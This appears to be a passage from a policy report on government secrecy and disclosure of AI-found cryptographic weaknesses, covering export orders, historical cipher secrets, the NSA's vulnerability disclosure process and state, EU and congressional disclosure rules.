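The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the order Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff keep using the model. Reuters reported in July that Mythos was still available only to some trusted US organisations, even though Commerce had lifted the order.

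The EU's new powers would not have helped, because the Commission can take a model off the European market but can't make an American company offer one. If the Commission demanded access to a model while a US order forbade the developer to give foreigners access, the developer would have to defy the Commission, violate the US order, or withdraw the model from Europe.

The US government can share a model's discovery with an ally without sharing the model, as the NSA did when it told Britain's cyber centre about the weakness behind the December warning. The ally can then repair its own networks, but it depends on the United States to tell it about the next flaw.

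A restriction by one country is also less effective when users can get similar capabilities from another. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese model could reproduce the hacking demonstration that led to the June order. China's draft could affect countries that rely on its open models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects Indian businesses to face uncertainty about future releases. Models they have already downloaded would keep working, and foreign developers could build on them without the Chinese government's approval.

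Findings are even harder for one country to contain. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. Researchers at Stanford and MIT made the same discoveries independently within a few years and published them. Secrecy gave Britain a short lead, but for the next two decades it mostly hid the fact that GCHQ had made the discoveries first.

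Courts may also refuse to protect a secret that is available abroad. In the 1980s the British government obtained injunctions against newspapers that wanted to print material from *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The book came out in the United States in July 1987, and Britons could easily bring copies home. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated freedom of expression by keeping the injunctions in force after the American publication. A British court asked to suppress a proof already on a foreign website would have to take that ruling into account.

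Restrictions can also encourage rivals to adopt their own. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, and the founder of the Chinese security company 360 has called for a Chinese equivalent. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers another explanation for Beijing's tighter controls: China's leaders tend to reassert control when they feel technologically strong. Both motives could have contributed to the October draft, since by then China had models worth protecting and an American example to follow.

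## Arguments for and against keeping AI capabilities secret

Officials in Washington and Beijing have different reasons for restricting AI, but the argument for keeping a dangerous finding secret is much the same anywhere. It has four premises:

1. Some findings would let people do widespread harm before anyone has a defence.
2. Withholding such a finding delays attackers.
3. Officials can recognise these findings before they become public.
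4. The delay is worth more than what defenders and scientists lose by it.

A case for a few weeks' silence needs much weaker versions of these premises than a case for permanent secrecy does.

### Whether the harm would come before the defence

Some people at the AI companies hold the first premise. Anthropic relied on it when it kept Mythos Preview off the market, and Mark Chen reportedly did the same when he restricted OpenAI's work on cryptography.

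The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, is less worried. He sees a big difference between a publishable result and one that breaks the encryption on real traffic, because cryptographers expect breakthroughs and design their algorithms to withstand them. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, adds that a formally verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it.

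Anthropic's lattice papers fit this view well, since the attack needed far too much computing power to be practical. The undisclosed discoveries behind the December warning fit less well because they affect systems in use. The premise is probably false for most alarming mathematical results and true for a few, such as the working attack code in the test case.

### How much time a secret buys

Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's safeguards, so the time such models take to match the best closed ones roughly indicates how long attackers must wait for a closed model's abilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old.

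Defenders usually need longer. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) set a 2029 target for moving fully to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) brought the target forward to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research as one reason. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports that Cloudflare should finish at the end of 2027. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will also stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, if their keys rely on the elliptic curve P-256.

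Official timetables are slower. WPXI reports that officials in the United States and elsewhere want quantum-resistant encryption by 2031, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that some government deadlines run to 2035.

In a simple model, outsiders have the same chance *p* of finding the result in any given month, so the chance that it stays secret for *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average wait until they find it is ten months if *p* is 10%, slightly longer than the open-weight lag, and about eight years if *p* is 1%. Both rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

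| Change | Months from December 2026 | Chance the secret lasts, at 10% a month | At 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome drops P-256 certificate authorities | 3.5 | 69% | 97% |
| Cloudflare finishes its own move (end of 2027) | 13 | 25% | 88% |
| Official targets for 2031 (end of year) | 61 | Under 1% | 54% |
| Latest official deadlines (end of 2035) | 109 | Under 1% | 33% |

At the faster rate, a secret would probably last long enough for a change to browsers but not for a change of encryption across the economy. At the slower rate, it would have a fair chance of lasting until 2031. The case for long secrecy therefore depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows.

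The open-weight lag is a poor estimate of that number because it measures general ability, and rediscovering one particular result can take much more or much less time. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the search is not very hard for a company with a strong enough model. Outsiders now know there is something to find, and Chrome's deadline is a hint about where to look. But both companies were using unreleased models, and the lag estimates start when a closed model comes out, so an outsider might have to wait longer than eight months for an equally strong open-weight model.

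Rediscovering a secret can take far longer than average. In 1974, IBM researchers designing DES, later the standard American cipher, discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, they kept it secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. That sixteen-year gap is a poor guide to how long similar secrets will last now that models can search for attacks day and night.

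The migration dates are also uncertain. Cloudflare brought its target forward by two years eight months after setting it, and other organisations might move faster too once they are worried enough. Secrecy can be useful even if it ends before every system has migrated, because banks and power companies could migrate first.

Upgrading encryption later does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. To protect those, the weakness would have to stay secret until their contents no longer matter, which may take decades for a diplomatic cable. Forged digital signatures are easier to manage because they work only while systems still accept the old signature method. Secrecy with a fixed end date therefore makes more sense for a weakness in signatures than for one in encryption.

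### What defenders lose

Secrecy can slow the repairs it is meant to allow time for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, 73% of people's browser connections through Cloudflare use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, support it. Cloudflare turned on the new encryption for every site it serves in 2022, but the share of human traffic using it did not pass half until October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The operators of the remaining servers must now decide whether to spend money on upgrading because of a warning that gives no details.

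A discoverer can sometimes prove that a danger is real without explaining it. In spring 2026 Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Cloudflare, Google kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google has the algorithm without revealing how it works. A company with a practical attack on a cipher could prove it more simply by solving a public challenge. Attackers can infer from either kind of proof that a search is worthwhile, but they could already infer that from the December warning, so publishing such a proof now would reveal little more.

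Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends short, dated statements that separate what experts know, what remains confidential and what people should do. Its model is the public updates on asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency cut its public estimate of the chance of an impact from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week. Updates about a cipher are riskier than updates about an asteroid, because an attacker can learn something from each one. The proposal would work best for the advice to defenders, which has to be public anyway.

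When a result is kept secret, other scientists can't find its mistakes or build on it. The loss is small if a paper appears three months late, but it grows if researchers abandon a subject because they expect officials to intervene. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in late 2025 that people who estimate what it takes to break deployed cryptography would stop publishing, partly to avoid helping adversaries. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that this had happened. Without published estimates, other researchers can't check whether the official deadlines for replacing that cryptography are soon enough.

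### Whether officials can pick the right findings

The events of 2026 give the least support to the premise that officials can recognise dangerous findings in time. Transformer objects that the June order against Anthropic followed a single bypass report, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold of danger. Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same thing. Officials may also withhold a report for reasons unrelated to security, as they reportedly did with the 2024 tests of AI safeguards.

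The December warning is better evidence for the officials, because British specialists agreed that the discovery was new and valid. But the companies found the weaknesses and brought them to the government, so the case shows that officials can recognise a serious finding when it is reported to them, which is easier than spotting one first. The system also depends on companies' willingness to report, and a laboratory that expects a ban has a reason to report late or not search at all.

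Knodel sees the Cryptography Incident Review Group as the important part of the November episode. Outside experts judged the result, and anyone could compare their assessment with the papers. This is a good way to decide how dangerous a result is, although it depends on people keeping the result quiet beforehand.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA both protects and breaks codes, so it may prefer to keep secret a weakness that exists on both sides. In the case of DES, keeping the new attack secret served both aims. IBM had designed DES to resist the attack, so DES users were safe from it, while people who relied on weaker ciphers did not know they were exposed.

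Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if others learn how to exploit it. In 2017 attackers spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals, using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows stolen from the NSA. The agency had reportedly kept the flaw secret for about five years. In January 2020 it instead told Microsoft about a major flaw in Windows 10. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) quotes a Washington Post report that called this a major shift.

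The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). *Taking a Hard Look at the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Ambastha, 2019) traces it to a working group under President George W. Bush in 2008. The public learned of it in 2014, and the Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the product's maker, or buys knowledge of one, can submit it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. A board with members from several agencies then decides. The NSA, which has a strong interest in secrecy, manages the process as its secretariat but doesn't decide alone.

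The process could cover a company's finding, but only in a limited way. If the laboratory in the test case gave the NSA its proof, the agency would know of a flaw that the makers of banking software don't, and the board could consider whether to tell them. But the charter exempts information that an agency receives under an agreement with a partner, so a confidentiality agreement between the laboratory and the NSA might keep the proof out of the ordinary review.

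The board's decision binds only the government, so the laboratory can still publish the weakness even if the board votes to keep it secret. The process also doesn't cover requests to pause research, because the board rules on flaws that an agency already has. No public account shows whether the board considered the discoveries of 2026.

The process applies more directly to flaws the NSA finds itself, for example through the AI-assisted testing that Cornelißen mentions. If the agency has found a usable flaw that way, the board should be weighing whether to disclose it.

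Foreign Policy's *Is the NSA Doing More Harm Than Good in Not Disclosing Exploits?* (2017) argues that disclosing a software flaw makes the country safer only if an adversary already knows about it or finds it independently. This was a reasonable defence of secrecy when few people could find such flaws, but it weakens as more companies build models that can, because independent discovery becomes more likely.

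The benefit of fixing a flaw also depends on how many flaws there are. Security expert Dan Geer, quoted in OODA Loop, pointed out that fixing one flaw out of six helps a good deal, while fixing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference. Ordinary software may be closer to the second case, given how many serious flaws partners have found with Mythos. Most of the internet relies on only a few public-key methods, so fixing a weakness in one of them should help much more.

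The December warning is evidence that the NSA did not want only to keep the weakness for spying, since an agency with that sole aim would be unlikely to urge the world to replace vulnerable encryption. But a warning without details works best on people who already follow the NSA's advice, such as the operators of American government networks. Foreign organisations that distrust the agency may replace their encryption later, leaving their communications readable for longer, so the warning could also have served the NSA's interest in espionage.

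### Laws that require companies to publish

Some laws push developers toward disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that includes a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

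Neither law requires a company to publish every dangerous result its model produces. Under California's SB 53, a developer could report that its model is unusually good at breaking ciphers and leave out the proof. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal law. A valid federal secrecy order would therefore conflict little with SB 53.

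A developer that uses the exception must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. If a passage were removed for reasons of national security, readers would know that something had been withheld, though not what it was. They also wouldn't know whether an official had asked for the redaction, because the company can make one on its own. For a model that stays inside the company, SB 53 provides for the developer to send summaries of risk assessments to the state office in confidence, so the public would see nothing.

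Under the EU's AI Act, most safety information goes to regulators. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, whose staff must protect trade secrets and national security interests. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice agreed to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these help to assess or reduce the risk, but they may leave out details if publishing them would weaken their safeguards.

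The EU AI Act's national security exclusion doesn't free a company from its duties over a commercial model just because the NSA considers one of its discoveries sensitive. An American secrecy order could therefore conflict with a duty to inform the AI Office, just as an export order could conflict with a demand for access. No such conflict has become public.

Developers disagreed about disclosure well before these events. In March 2025, Google urged the White House to avoid overbroad disclosure requirements like those the EU was considering, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

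### Four ways to organise the decision

Anthropic wants any government power to stop a release to come from a statute, with criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In its March 2025 submission, it accepted that developers should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks. A statute would give companies and courts a known set of rules to work from. Its main disadvantage is that models change faster than Congress can legislate, so the criteria could be out of date before the first case.

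OpenAI accepts a temporary government review but doesn't want it to become the default. It took this position in June, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to organisations that, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the federal government had vetted. This position is sensible, but without a rule on when a temporary review ends, nothing prevents officials from asking for another with each new model.

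Under De Mooy's plan for public thresholds and classified tests, each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If officials stopped reporting on the process, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and continued lapses would end the system unless Congress renewed it. Officials could adopt much of this for a voluntary scheme without new legislation, but they would need a statute to make review compulsory because courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in law, as Just Security points out.

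The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes requiring government approval before a model's release. It argues that voluntary testing by CAISI is enough, and that even a well-intentioned approval requirement will become a political tool for a later administration. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which laboratories would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Stratfor objects that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. However, a developer can refuse to take part in a purely voluntary system, and that developer may have the most dangerous model.

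The delay figures support a short review with a fixed end. A few weeks may be enough to warn banks or repair a browser, and a delay of that length does little harm to science. The harm from an open-ended restriction grows every month, while the chance that it still protects a secret falls. These are reasons to set deadlines, as Anthropic and De Mooy propose, whichever of the two forms the law takes.

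All four proposals mainly concern model releases, so, like the current review, they would let the laboratory in the test case publish its proof. A law that extended the review to findings would have to overcome the constitutional protection of speech.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on any of these models by early December 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, which would probably leave the strongest state disclosure duties in place. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

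The AI Incident Reporting Act, which is narrower than the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents that companies report to it. Legislators could then question officials about a danger the public can't yet hear about, though they would learn only about incidents, not every withheld discovery.

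Another bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would help companies guard their own secrets. Senators from both parties introduced it in November 2025. It would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI systems from foreign theft, including ways to secure model weights. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* does not mention any power to stop a company from releasing a model or publishing a result.

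Bills that have not passed will lapse when the session ends in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting and for the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.
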